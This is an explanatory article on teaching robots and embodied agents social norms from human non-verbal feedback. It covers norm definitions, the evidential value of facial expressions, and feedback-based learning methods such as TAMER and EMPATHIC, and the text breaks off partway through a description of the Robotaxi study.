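# Learning Social Norms from Human Non-Verbal Feedback in Robots and Other Embodied Agents

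## Social norms, non-verbal signals and robots that learn

Robots now work in airports, hospitals and care homes, where people expect them to follow social norms but rarely state those norms. People do show when a robot gets something wrong, by frowning, stepping back, holding up a palm or looking away. Researchers in robotics and machine learning are trying to use this non-verbal feedback to teach social norms to embodied agents. Non-verbal feedback is information about an agent's behaviour that comes through gesture, facial expression, gaze, posture, distance or movement. An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated character with a body and a position, that acts in a space it shares with others.

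Suppose a care-home robot is carrying a cup of tea across the common room. Two residents stand in its way, talking face to face, with a gap between them wide enough for the robot. The robot takes the shortest route, which runs through the gap. It touches nobody and spills nothing, but one of the residents frowns.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar norms, starts from much the same setting. A new member of staff, or a robot in the same room, has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these norms down, and the staff member learns most of them by watching others and noticing disapproval.

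### What a social norm is

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members may do, which people uphold by responding to breaches. A sanction is any response that marks behaviour as a breach, from a frown to a formal penalty. This broad use of the word is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts disapproval through body language as enforcement, along with criticism, gossip and ostracism. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also count mockery and exclusion as sanctions and stress that sanctions often come from third parties. For example, a nurse who frowns at a robot from across the room is sanctioning it, even if it never got in her way.

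Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put the idea in a form that a programmer can use. For them a norm is an instruction to do something, or not to do it, in a given context. It exists only if enough people in the community demand of each other that they follow it, and do in fact follow it. They write

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D marks the action as forbidden, permitted or required, f is the strength of that demand, and P is how widely people comply. D and f together can form a single scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. In the care home, S would be the residents and staff, C two people in conversation, A walking between them, and D_f a fairly mild prohibition, perhaps −0.4.

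*Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of P for this norm on a university campus. The researchers sent 99 students on an errand and watched them come back through an outdoor hallway. At its entrance were two actors facing each other five feet apart, two chairs at the same distance, or nothing. Every student who met the chairs walked between them, but only 6 of the 51 who met the actors did. In larger experiments with passers-by, the odds of someone cutting through were about 34 times lower when the actors stood face to face than when they stood back to back. The norm also weakened once people broke it. The odds that a pedestrian would cut through nearly tripled if another had done so in the previous five seconds. These experiments involved no robots, so they describe what a robot would have to learn but don't test whether it could.

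*The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots in group settings, uses Kendon's term "O-space" for the shared space that people create when they face each other, which both members and outsiders treat as bounded. *TAGA* (2025), a method for steering robots around groups, counts crossing such a space as a norm violation and measures the fraction of a robot's steps that fall inside a group's outline.

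*Social Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on the condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is the entry's example of a shared habit that is not a norm, because nearly everyone does it whether or not they expect others to. A robot that only copied what most people do would therefore learn habits as well as norms. People's responses to breaches help to distinguish the two.

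### Four things the frown could be about

In a variant of the example, the resident who frowned dislikes having machines near her, but everyone else in the home would happily let the robot through. She has a preference, which Malle and colleagues distinguish from a norm using the example of coffee. Many people take milk in their coffee without demanding that others do, whereas people in a coffee shop do demand that others queue. The robot should give this resident more room but need not change its behaviour towards anyone else.

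A robot that moves so fast it nearly catches a walking frame breaches a safety requirement, whether or not anyone sees it or minds. Safe movement can still break a norm. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of two cleaning robots in a European airport. The robots could move around the building without colliding with people, but one headed for a small gap in a café queue, stopped there and wiggled from side to side while the customers moved apart and stared at it.

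The problem may also be that the resident did not order the tea, which is a failed task rather than a broken norm. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) sorted the robots' errors in 201 videos into norm violations, such as asking for directions a person had already given, and technical failures, such as dropping an object. People talked more when the robot broke a norm and less when it failed technically, so a robot may be able to detect some difference between the two, though from speech and not from the face.

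A frown fits all four cases because it shows that something is wrong for the person frowning but very little about which standard the robot missed. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that this is typical of social sanctions, since people often respond with silence, avoidance or a show of disapproval without naming the rule. The expression is also ambiguous. A lowered brow can accompany concentration, confusion and pain, according to *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, and the resident may be frowning at something her friend has just said. Several causes can also apply at once, as when a robot brings the wrong drink too fast through the middle of a conversation.

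A robot needs more evidence than a single frown to tell these explanations apart. If other residents also frown when the robot passes between them, a norm is a more likely cause than a private dislike. If the frown goes away when the robot goes through the same gap slowly, speed was probably the problem.

### Directed gestures and reactions

The resident could have raised a palm instead. That would have been a directed gesture, a movement someone makes to tell the agent something. Her frown was a reaction, a response to the agent's behaviour that the person does not intend as a message to it. A wince and a step back are reactions too. Researchers also call reactions implicit feedback. Giuliani and colleagues summarise an older classification by Ekman and Friesen, in which "emblems" are gestures with an agreed meaning in some group, like a thumbs up, and "affect displays" convey an emotional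 state through the face or posture. A raised palm is an emblem, and most frowns are affect displays.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why robots might learn from people's reactions even though gestures are clearer. People already scowl at robot vacuum cleaners, so learning from the scowl requires no extra work from them. However, reactions probably carry less information in a given time than deliberate teaching, and may be harder to read correctly.

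The boundary between reactions and directed gestures is blurred, since a resident who glares at the robot until it leaves is plainly sending it a message. The distinction also doesn't determine which signals are sanctions. A wince at a near-collision is a reaction but need not mean that any norm was broken, and a nurse's wagging finger is both a directed gesture and a sanction.

A robot can respond well to a non-verbal signal without learning from it. For example, it might stop whenever someone raises a palm but take the same route the next day. Stopping, backing out of the gap between two residents and waiting are all responses. The robot has learned if, the next day, it goes around a different pair of residents before anyone frowns.

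### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, the policy "take the shortest free path" led the robot through the conversation. A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives scores and adjusts its policy to raise its expected total score.

Say the designers give the robot 10 points for delivering the tea and take off 1 point for each second of walking. The route through the gap takes 6 seconds and scores 4. The route round the residents takes 9 seconds and scores 1, so the robot will go through the gap every time.

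The designers can now add a penalty for sanctions. Li and colleagues use the simplest version,

reward = task reward − λω

where ω is 1 if the agent has just received a sanction and 0 if it has not, and λ is the size of the penalty. Let λ be 5, and let someone frown on four trips out of five. The short route then averages 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0 points, which is worse than the 1 point for going round. With λ at 3 it averages 1.6, and the robot keeps walking through conversations, frowns and all. The choice of λ decides how much annoyance three seconds are worth.

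The robot does not know these averages at the start, so it keeps an estimate for each route. After every trip, it moves that route's estimate part of the way, say a fifth, towards the score it just received. A trip through the gap that earns a frown scores −1, which lowers the estimate from 4 to 3. After the robot has interrupted five conversations and received five frowns in a row, the estimate is about 0.64. This is below the 1 point for the long way round, so the policy changes.

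According to Malle and colleagues, a reward function represents one person's preference and a community's norm in the same way unless designers build in further distinctions. The robot loses the same 5 points whether it broke a norm of the house or came too close to the one resident who dislikes machines, and the penalty doesn't show how many other people the lesson applies to.

### Explicit rule-based alignment

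The other option is explicit rule-based alignment, which governs an agent by norms that people state in advance as code, constraints or written instructions, such as "Do not pass between two people who are talking." The two approaches differ in where the norm comes from, not in its format. For example, designers of navigation systems have long written norms as weighted terms in the cost of a path, and they can set the weights by hand or, as *SoGuDiff* (2026) notes, recover them from human demonstrations. Following a stated norm and discovering an unstated one also require different abilities. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on both in a simulated community. The model finished its task without breaching the norm in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to infer the norm, and in 90.7% when they told it the norm.

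### From one reaction to a norm

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines "normative competence" as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. For a robot that has to read faces and bodies, it helps to divide this process further into five steps.

1. Detect the reaction. The robot's sensors have to pick up the frown in the first place. Its camera may point ahead while the resident's face is already behind it, and Cui and colleagues note that some natural expressions last less than half a second.

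2. Interpret it. The robot has to estimate whether the frown expresses disapproval of its behaviour, and if so whether a norm, a preference, a safety requirement or the task is at stake.

3. Tie it to an action. Just before the frown the robot turned, sped up and entered the gap, and any of these could be the offence. Engineers call this problem credit assignment. Timing makes it harder, because people react after a variable delay and sometimes before the event, when they see it coming.

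4. Generalise it. "Never pass between these two residents" is too narrow a lesson. "Never pass between any two things" is too broad, and would stop the robot at a pair of chairs. The pedestrians whom Terwilliger and colleagues observed drew the line by gaze, talk, distance and the way people's bodies faced. Copying other people is no substitute for this step. Wynn and colleagues found that agents built on language models copied other agents' irrelevant quirks along with the norm that the group actually enforced.

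5. Act on it. The robot has to take the longer route even when the short one would save time. It also has to recognise the exceptions. Malle and colleagues argue that a strong prescription should override a moderate prohibition, so a robot bringing urgent medication may have good reason to go through the gap.

Experiments usually remove the need for some of these steps. In the simulation that Li and colleagues built, a red X appears on any agent at the moment it breaks the norm. The models don't have to read faces, and the timing of the mark largely shows which action was at fault, so the scores mostly reflect how well the models generalise and act. Even so, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a breach in only 55.3% of episodes. The models revised their beliefs mainly after sanctions for their own moves and made much less use of sanctions on others. A robot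 that learned this way among residents would have to break more norms itself in order to learn them. Cui and colleagues worked on the earlier steps, training a model to estimate from people's faces how well a simulated taxi was doing. The scores it had to recover came from the rules of a game rather than a community's norms.

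## What people's reactions reveal, and what they leave unclear

Suppose the care-home robot has detected the resident's frown. How much the frown should change the robot's behaviour depends on how often she frowns when the robot has done nothing wrong, such as when she is concentrating on a crossword.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio. Here it is the probability of seeing a signal when something is wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it when nothing is:

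likelihood ratio = P(signal | something is wrong) / P(signal | nothing is wrong)

A signal with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, because people produce it equally often whether or not there is a problem. A ratio above 1 is evidence of a problem, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against one. The robot multiplies the ratio by the odds of a problem before the signal appeared to get the odds afterward. If the robot makes a mistake on one trip in ten, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A signal with a ratio of 2.5 raises them to 2.5 to 9, a probability of about 22%, so the robot probably did nothing wrong. A signal with a ratio of 21 raises them to 21 to 9, or 70%.

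Both ratios come from *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), in which 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time. The robot made some accidental mistakes and one deliberate one, either adding three extra moves or stopping after the first move. After each attempt, the robot asked whether it had got the dance right. The participants did not know that the researchers were interested in their reactions.

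On average, people frowned 0.53 times for each limb the robot got wrong and 0.21 times for each limb it got right, a ratio of 2.5. They shook their heads 0.21 times for each wrong limb and 0.01 times for each right one, a ratio of 21. These are average counts, not strictly probabilities. Because the 0.01 is rounded, the ratio for head shakes could be anywhere from about 14 to 43, even within this small group.

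The coders defined a frown by the mouth and separately counted lowered eyebrows, which had a ratio of about 4. A robot that sees both should not simply multiply the frown's ratio of 2.5 by 4, because people often turn down the mouth and lower the brow together, and multiplying would count that one expression twice.

Hayes and colleagues counted about twice as many smiles and nods per limb when the robot made a mistake as when it danced correctly, even though they describe these apparent signs of approval as common during correct dancing. Some participants may have found the first mistake funny. The coding method may also explain some of the nods, because the coders linked everything a person did during a limb's sequence to the mistake, including any nods at moves the robot got right.

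### A coffee robot in a university hallway

People who are teaching a robot to dance have a reason to watch it. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody has to watch the robot. They put a coffee-making robot arm in the hallway of a university building for about three weeks, where it ran for six hours at a time without an experimenter present. Passers-by who stepped over a taped line and consented to recording could order coffee on a touch screen. The researchers programmed four kinds of error to occur at random, such as leaving out the coffee capsule or failing to put a cup under the machine. The robot also made unplanned errors.

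The study covers 49 people and 39 complete interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. Participants encountered 43 errors and visibly reacted to 42 of them. On average, the first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the person could first have noticed the error and lasted 9.5 seconds. The standard deviation of the delay was 36.6 seconds, so a few people must have reacted very late. By then the robot could be several steps further on, which makes credit assignment harder.

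People reacted again to the consequences of 14 of the 22 errors that the robot did not immediately recover from, and in most of these cases their reactions became more explicit. In one case, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, mimed putting it in the machine and brewed a cup of hot water. One participant first said "Oh no" and later explained that the machine wouldn't brew without a capsule.

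People reacted to 98% of the robot's errors, but they also smiled, talked and waved their hands when it was working properly. The 98% figure is only the numerator of the likelihood ratio that a robot needs to infer an error from a reaction. Stiber and colleagues counted how often each signal followed an error and how often it appeared during the rest of an interaction.

| Signal | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors | Rough ratio |
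|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% | 8 |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% | undefined |
| Shaking the head | 9% | 3% | 3 |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% | 0.4 |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% | 1.1 |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% | undefined |
| Walking away | 7% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Gesturing with the hands | 30% | 38% | 0.8 |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% | undefined |

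The ratios are only illustrations, because the first column's denominator is the number of errors and the second's is the number of whole interactions, which lasted more than five minutes on average. People had far more time to smile during a whole interaction than during an error, so the true ratio for a smile at a given moment may be well above 1. This would fit the dance lesson, where people smiled more at mistakes.

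A grimace isn't conclusive proof of an error, even though nobody grimaced in the 39 interactions without one. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and at that rate grimaces would be less than three times as common in interactions with an error, where the rate was 21%. The 3% for shocked expressions represents a single interaction.

Despite these reservations, the rarer expressions look more useful than the common ones. But a robot that relied only on grimaces would have missed about four in five errors, so it would need other signals too.

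### Gaze, posture, distance and hands

People looked and leaned towards the part of the machine that had gone wrong, and Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this to locate the fault. Looking away is harder to interpret because its relationship to errors differed between settings. In the dance lesson, people glanced away nearly twice as often during incorrect sequences as during correct ones. In the hallway, people looked away less often in response to errors than during the rest of the interaction, because passers-by kept attracting their attention.

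In the hallway, posture and distance were weak evidence that the robot had made an error. People leaned in both to watch errors and to watch the robot make coffee. A few walked away after errors, but a few also left while everything was going well, perhaps because coffee takes several minutes. Freezing was stronger evidence, since people froze only in response to errors. None of this shows how people would move around a robot that was moving through a room, where a step back could mean that it had come too close.

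Hand movements range from vague waving to pointing at the fault. The clearest signal was physical help, such as putting a cup under the machine when the robot had forgotten it. People helped after 44% of errors and never otherwise. Help can also show the robot how to fix the problem, although some participants helped incorrectly, caused new errors and blamed the robot for them.

### Correct actions, companions and phones

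Some participants mistook three of the robot's correct actions for errors. The robot gripped the cups tightly so as not to drop them, used two cups together so that a full one would not be too hot, and pulled hard on the capsule dispenser. Those who reacted did so because the robot's actions did not match their expectations. This is partly useful to a robot learning social norms, since norms consist of expectations. But if the coffee robot loosened its grip whenever someone looked alarmed, it would soon start to drop cups.

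Nearly all the errors in the coffee machine study were task failures, such as a missed button. Giuliani and colleagues found that people reacted differently to norm violations and technical failures, so the ratios from the coffee machine study may not apply to norm violations, such as a robot interrupting a conversation.

Being in a group made people more expressive. Every group member reacted to the robot's errors, whereas some people on their own did not. Groups also said something informative about 96% of the errors they saw, compared with 15% for people alone. A robot that read only faces and bodies would miss much of this information because it was in their speech. But groups also produced 4.2 irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.1 for people alone, and their members smiled at each other as well as at the robot.

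Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a reaction that several people share. This makes sense if each person judged the robot independently. Two independent frowns, each with a ratio of 2.5, would have a combined ratio of about 6. But the researchers also found that one person's reaction could set off the others', and if the second resident frowns only because her friend did, her frown adds almost no evidence.

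Participants used their phones in 38% of interactions and filmed the robot in 44%. A phone can hide a person's face from the robot, and a person reading messages may not see the robot's error. When someone doesn't react, the robot learns very little about whether it did well.

### Do faces express fixed emotions?

Companies that sell software for reading faces often assume that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. This assumption comes from the basic-emotion view, whose best-known proponent is the psychologist Paul Ekman. It holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial configuration. The configuration for anger is lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tense lower lids and tightened lips. People vary around this pattern, and proponents attribute larger departures to separate influences, such as a learned rule against showing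 anger to guests.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, tested this view for reliability, meaning how consistently people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and specificity, meaning how rarely they make it when they don't. The review cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 22% of emotional episodes on average, and between 11% and 35% depending on the emotion. The reviewers accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but argue that an observer cannot safely infer the emotion from the face because people also express anger in many other ways and scowl for many other reasons.

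*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) also concludes that emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial expressions. The average co-occurrence was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when the analysis included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It notes that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that some of the original exclusions made it look smaller than it is.

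The two sides largely apply different standards to the same numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for a psychological theory, but it means that differences in what people feel account for only about 9% of the variation in what their faces show. That is not much help to a robot trying to judge how one resident feels on one occasion.

The robot also needs the false-positive rate, which is how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. This rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, but Barrett and colleagues found that researchers rarely reported it. If people make an angry face in 22% of angry episodes and 2% of other moments, the ratio is 11, but it drops to 2 if they make that face in 11% of other moments. The absence of an angry face has a ratio of about 0.8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so a calm expression is poor evidence that someone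 is content.

Posed expressions have made faces look easier to read than they are. According to Barrett and colleagues, people come closer to the textbook expressions when asked to pose an emotion than when they feel it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that even actors responding to detailed scenarios portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused what people feel with how their expressions look to others. A robot trained on posed faces could learn to recognise performed expressions without learning to recognise felt emotions.

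There is better evidence that people use similar expressions in similar situations. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) applied machine learning to recordings of natural behaviour and found that the links between expressions and contexts were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. Keltner told Anwar, in an article for the University of California, that this supported Darwin's theory that emotional expression is universal. But the finding doesn't show what people feel when they make these expressions or how others interpret them. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania perceive emotions in faces in the supposedly universal way.

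A robot can avoid part of this dispute because it does not have to name an emotion. It has to determine whether its behaviour was a problem, and it can look for direct links between facial movements and mistakes, as Hayes and colleagues did. Models that turn reactions into a score can work the same way. However, the dispute does rule out a fixed dictionary in which every scowl means the same thing.

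Context can change the meaning of an expression. *Context Reconsidered* uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression viewers readily misread until they learn that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. In *Context2*, Candon and Vázquez describe a cook who smiles at a robot. If the robot has just handed over a spoon, the cook is probably pleased with the help, but if it is only standing there watching, the smile may be a sign of awkwardness.

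Candon and Vázquez also tested the value of context, in an online study of 194 people who played a video game with a computer-controlled partner. They trained several kinds of model to predict which of two styles of help each player preferred. Every kind did best when given data on the player's nonverbal reactions and at least one other type of context, such as game events or the player's demographics. Adding all the available context did not always help. All the models also had the players' survey answers, so the study does not show that a robot could infer preferences from nonverbal reactions and context alone.

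### Differences between people and cultures

People differ in how much they show. Three of the 11 dance teachers barely reacted, even to mistakes they later reported, while one reacted more than twice as often as the average. Another participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot it had danced correctly. A robot would need to know roughly how each person normally behaves before it could judge how much that person's reaction means.

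Autistic and non-autistic people may also use different parts of the face. *Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) used motion capture to record posed expressions from 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. The autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows to show anger, and their smiles were less exaggerated and did not reach the eyes. A robot that relied mainly on lowered brows to detect disapproval might therefore miss it more often in autistic people, although spontaneous expressions could differ from posed ones.

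In *How Neurotypical and Autistic Children Interact Nonverbally with Anthropomorphic Agents*, Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues (2026) studied 10 autistic and 4 non-autistic children aged 7 to 12. Each child interacted without speech with six virtual characters on a television screen, including a penguin, a banana and a toilet, which a hidden person controlled. The researchers recorded 563 interactions and found no significant difference between the groups in how many behaviours the children produced, but with only four non-autistic children, the study could easily have missed a difference.

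Three autistic children and one non-autistic child each repeated a movement whose purpose was unclear, such as flapping a hand, blinking hard or making a telescope shape with the fingers. One researcher thought the child who flapped a hand might be testing whether the character would respond, but hand-flapping is also a common autistic mannerism. A robot that took it for a wave or a signal to go away could learn from a movement unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Another child ignored the suggestion to use gestures and instead drew an igloo for the penguin character and held up a real banana to the banana character.

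Cultures differ more in how people manage their expressions than in the expressions themselves. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that spontaneous expressions were largely similar across cultures, while posed ones varied more. Intensity and masking also varied. In one experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful videos. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students hid their negative feelings behind smiles, while the American students' expressions did not change.

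A robot might get a signal that is more comparable across cultures if it reads people's faces at the first moment of a reaction, before they mask their feelings. Gallant and colleagues report that, in studies of Olympic athletes, people from different cultures reacted alike at the moment of victory or defeat, then adjusted their faces according to cultural norms within the next few seconds. None of these studies tested whether people mask their feelings in front of a robot as they do in front of a professor.

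### Why interaction history matters

The same person may react differently to the same behaviour a week later, or even half an hour later. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two datasets that let researchers follow such changes. For the first, 72 people each played six rounds of the video game Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot. In some rounds, the robot's spaceship crossed to the player's side of the screen to help. Software measured the player's facial muscle movements during these visits.

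Players' faces moved more during the visits in rounds three and four than in rounds five and six, and more at the first visit of round three than at the last visit of round four. The natural explanation is that the novelty wore off, but the robot also behaved differently in the last two rounds, when it helped only once, after it had finished off the enemies on its own side.

The second dataset comes from 40 people who sat for six photographs by a robot photographer. Before each photograph, the robot performed four actions, such as telling a joke or changing its pose. People became slightly less expressive over the whole session, but more expressive over the four actions before each photograph. The order of the actions explained little of the variation in people's expressions.

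Candon and colleagues warn that a robot that ignores how people's reactions change during an interaction could fail to respond to muted reactions late in it. Suppose a care-home robot interrupts conversations every day and gets fewer frowns each week. It could conclude that its manners have improved, when the residents have just got used to it or given up.

After several errors in a row, people in the coffee study tended either to lose interest or to get more involved. In 46% of the 13 interactions with more than one error, participants disengaged, for example by looking at a phone or walking off. In 69%, someone stepped in to help, and some interactions included both. Among the seven people who returned to the robot, five stopped filming it and three paid it less attention.

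Three of the seven also reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up, and another said "oh it worked this time". A robot would need to remember its earlier mistakes to make sense of reactions like these.

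## Turning reactions into a reward

In the tea-carrying example, the robot lost 5 points for every frown, and it was obvious which route had caused the penalty. In practice, a robot has to work out both the size of the penalty and the action it applies to. Researchers first studied this problem using trainers who deliberately pressed buttons to give feedback, and later used facial expressions instead.

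### Learning from button presses

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of what it just did and another to disapprove. The agent gets no other score. It uses the key presses to build a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer will respond to action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction.

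Suppose a trainer teaches the care-home robot this way. At first, the prediction Ĥ is 0 both for cutting between two residents and for going round them. The robot cuts through and the trainer presses the disapproval key, which counts as −1. The algorithm moves the prediction for cutting through a fifth of the way towards that score, to −0.2. Going round now has the higher prediction, so the robot tries that next. Knox and Stone found that their agents tried enough different actions without ever choosing at random, because disapproval of one action leads the agent to try another.

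Most reinforcement learning methods add up the rewards an agent can expect in the future. TAMER uses only the response to the current action, because it assumes that the trainer considered the consequences before pressing a key. That assumption is plausible for someone who has agreed to teach, but a resident may frown without weighing the consequences, for example when a robot wakes her for medication she needs. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant, VI-TAMER, that plans ahead to find the course of action that will collect the most approval over time.

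Nine people trained agents to play the video game Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines, while none of the learning algorithms in the comparison had cleared more than about 5 by then. The best of those algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Human feedback therefore made learning much faster but did not produce the best final player. In a second game, where 19 people trained a car to rock its way up a hill, TAMER led a well-tuned conventional algorithm for about five rounds before that algorithm caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

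These trainers knew the goal of the game, practised beforehand and meant every key press as feedback. The experiments test whether an agent can learn from clear signals, without requiring it to interpret facial expressions.

### Which action was the frown about?

The Tetris agents made less than one move per second, so trainers could respond to each move separately. The car in the hill game acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can press a key. Knox and Stone's solution to this credit assignment problem was to spread each key press over the recent actions, using a curve f that describes how long people usually take to respond. The share of credit for an action is the probability that the response was about it:

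credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the period, counted back from the key press, when the action was under way

The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the care-home robot cuts between the two residents at 0 seconds, stops at 2 seconds and beeps at 4 seconds, and one of them frowns at 5 seconds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose people react after 1, 3 or 5 seconds, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

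| Action | Time | Delay before the frown | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts through | 0 s | 5 s | 0.1 |
| Stops | 2 s | 3 s | 0.3 |
| Beeps | 4 s | 1 s | 0.6 |

If the frown counts as −1, all predictions start at 0 and the algorithm corrects half the error each time, the new predictions are −0.3 for beeping, −0.15 for stopping and −0.05 for cutting through. The robot has mostly learned not to beep, although the resident may well have been annoyed by the interruption.

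More experience can correct this if the robot varies what it does. Suppose it cuts through again the next day without stopping or beeping, and a frown follows one second later. The robot now assigns all the blame to cutting through, and its prediction for that action falls to −0.525, below its prediction for beeping. A robot that always beeped as it cut through could never tell which of the two caused the frowns. Beeping in other places without annoying anyone wouldn't help either, because TAMER doesn't update its predictions when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have stopped watching. A wrongly blamed action therefore stays blamed until someone shows approval of it.

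These shares depend on timing alone. If the designers thought cutting through was ten times as likely to draw a frown as stopping or beeping, they could multiply its share by ten and rescale the shares to add up to 1. Cutting through would then take 53% of the blame, beeping 32% and stopping 16%. But the designers would have built part of the norm into the robot themselves.

The delay curve also has to suit the signal. Knox and Stone's example curve has an average delay of just over half a second, and they ruled out anything under 0.2 seconds because nobody can respond that fast. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applied the same method to vocal feedback. Spontaneous reactions can be far slower, as with the coffee robot, and when people react in anticipation, a curve that covers only past actions will assign the reaction to the wrong one.

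### From a fixed table to a learned mapping

The simplest way to replace the keys with a face is to give each expression a fixed score. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used this method to train a small wheeled robot in a physical maze. A camera filmed a person's face, and software sorted the expression into one of eight categories. A happy face scored +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness scored −1. The robot combined this feedback with an ordinary reward for reaching the end of the maze, and relied on the person less as training went on.

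The robot learned its way through the maze even though the software gave the wrong sign about 15% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues also tested late and missing feedback in simulation. Random sign errors weaken the signal without reversing it. If 85% of the scores are right and 15% are reversed, a disapproved action averages −0.7 instead of −1, and the robot just needs more examples. A mistake in the table is more serious. If a resident smiles when she is embarrassed, the robot wrongly scores each smile as pleasure, and more examples reinforce the error.

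A robot can instead learn what expressions mean from data. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* used a neural network that learned to classify a trainer's expressions as positive or negative. According to Cui and colleagues, however, participants in both of these projects were told to teach the agent with their facial expressions. A scowl made for the robot's benefit is more like a deliberate gesture than an involuntary reaction. Cui and colleagues wanted to learn from people who were not trying to teach.

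### Learning from implicit human feedback as a formal problem

The framework that Cui and colleagues built for this, EMPATHIC, starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning task:

⟨S, A, T, R, d₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible situations, A is the set of actions, and T gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. R is the reward function, d₀ describes where the task starts, and γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Learning from implicit human feedback changes this to

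⟨S, A, T, R^H, X^H, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

R^H is the person's reward function, which the agent never sees. X^H is the set of reactions the agent might observe, and Ξ gives the probability of each reaction, given what the agent has done and what the person wants. In the care home, Ξ would include the chance that a resident who dislikes interruptions frowns when the robot interrupts her. The agent has to choose actions that score well under R^H, using only the reactions it observes.

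The definition allows a person's reactions to change as their expectations change, but assumes that R^H stays the same. It also describes one person at a time, so a robot that solved this problem perfectly would still have to find out whether the other people in the home agree.

To train a reaction mapping, researchers need examples of reactions labeled with the right answer, which they can't observe directly. Cui and colleagues solved this by giving people a financial reason to care about a reward function that the researchers already knew. Participants watched a simulated taxi, called Robotaxi, on an eight-by-eight grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car.

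The 17 participants, mostly computer science students, each started with $12 in poker chips. They paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, gained or lost chips depending on how it performed, and exchanged what was left for a gift card. The researchers let them choose their vehicle, hoping this would make them care more about the result, but the choice affected only its appearance. The taxi regularly picked a new target at random, so it often drove straight at roadblocks and parked cars. The researchers told participants only that they were recording their reactions for research.

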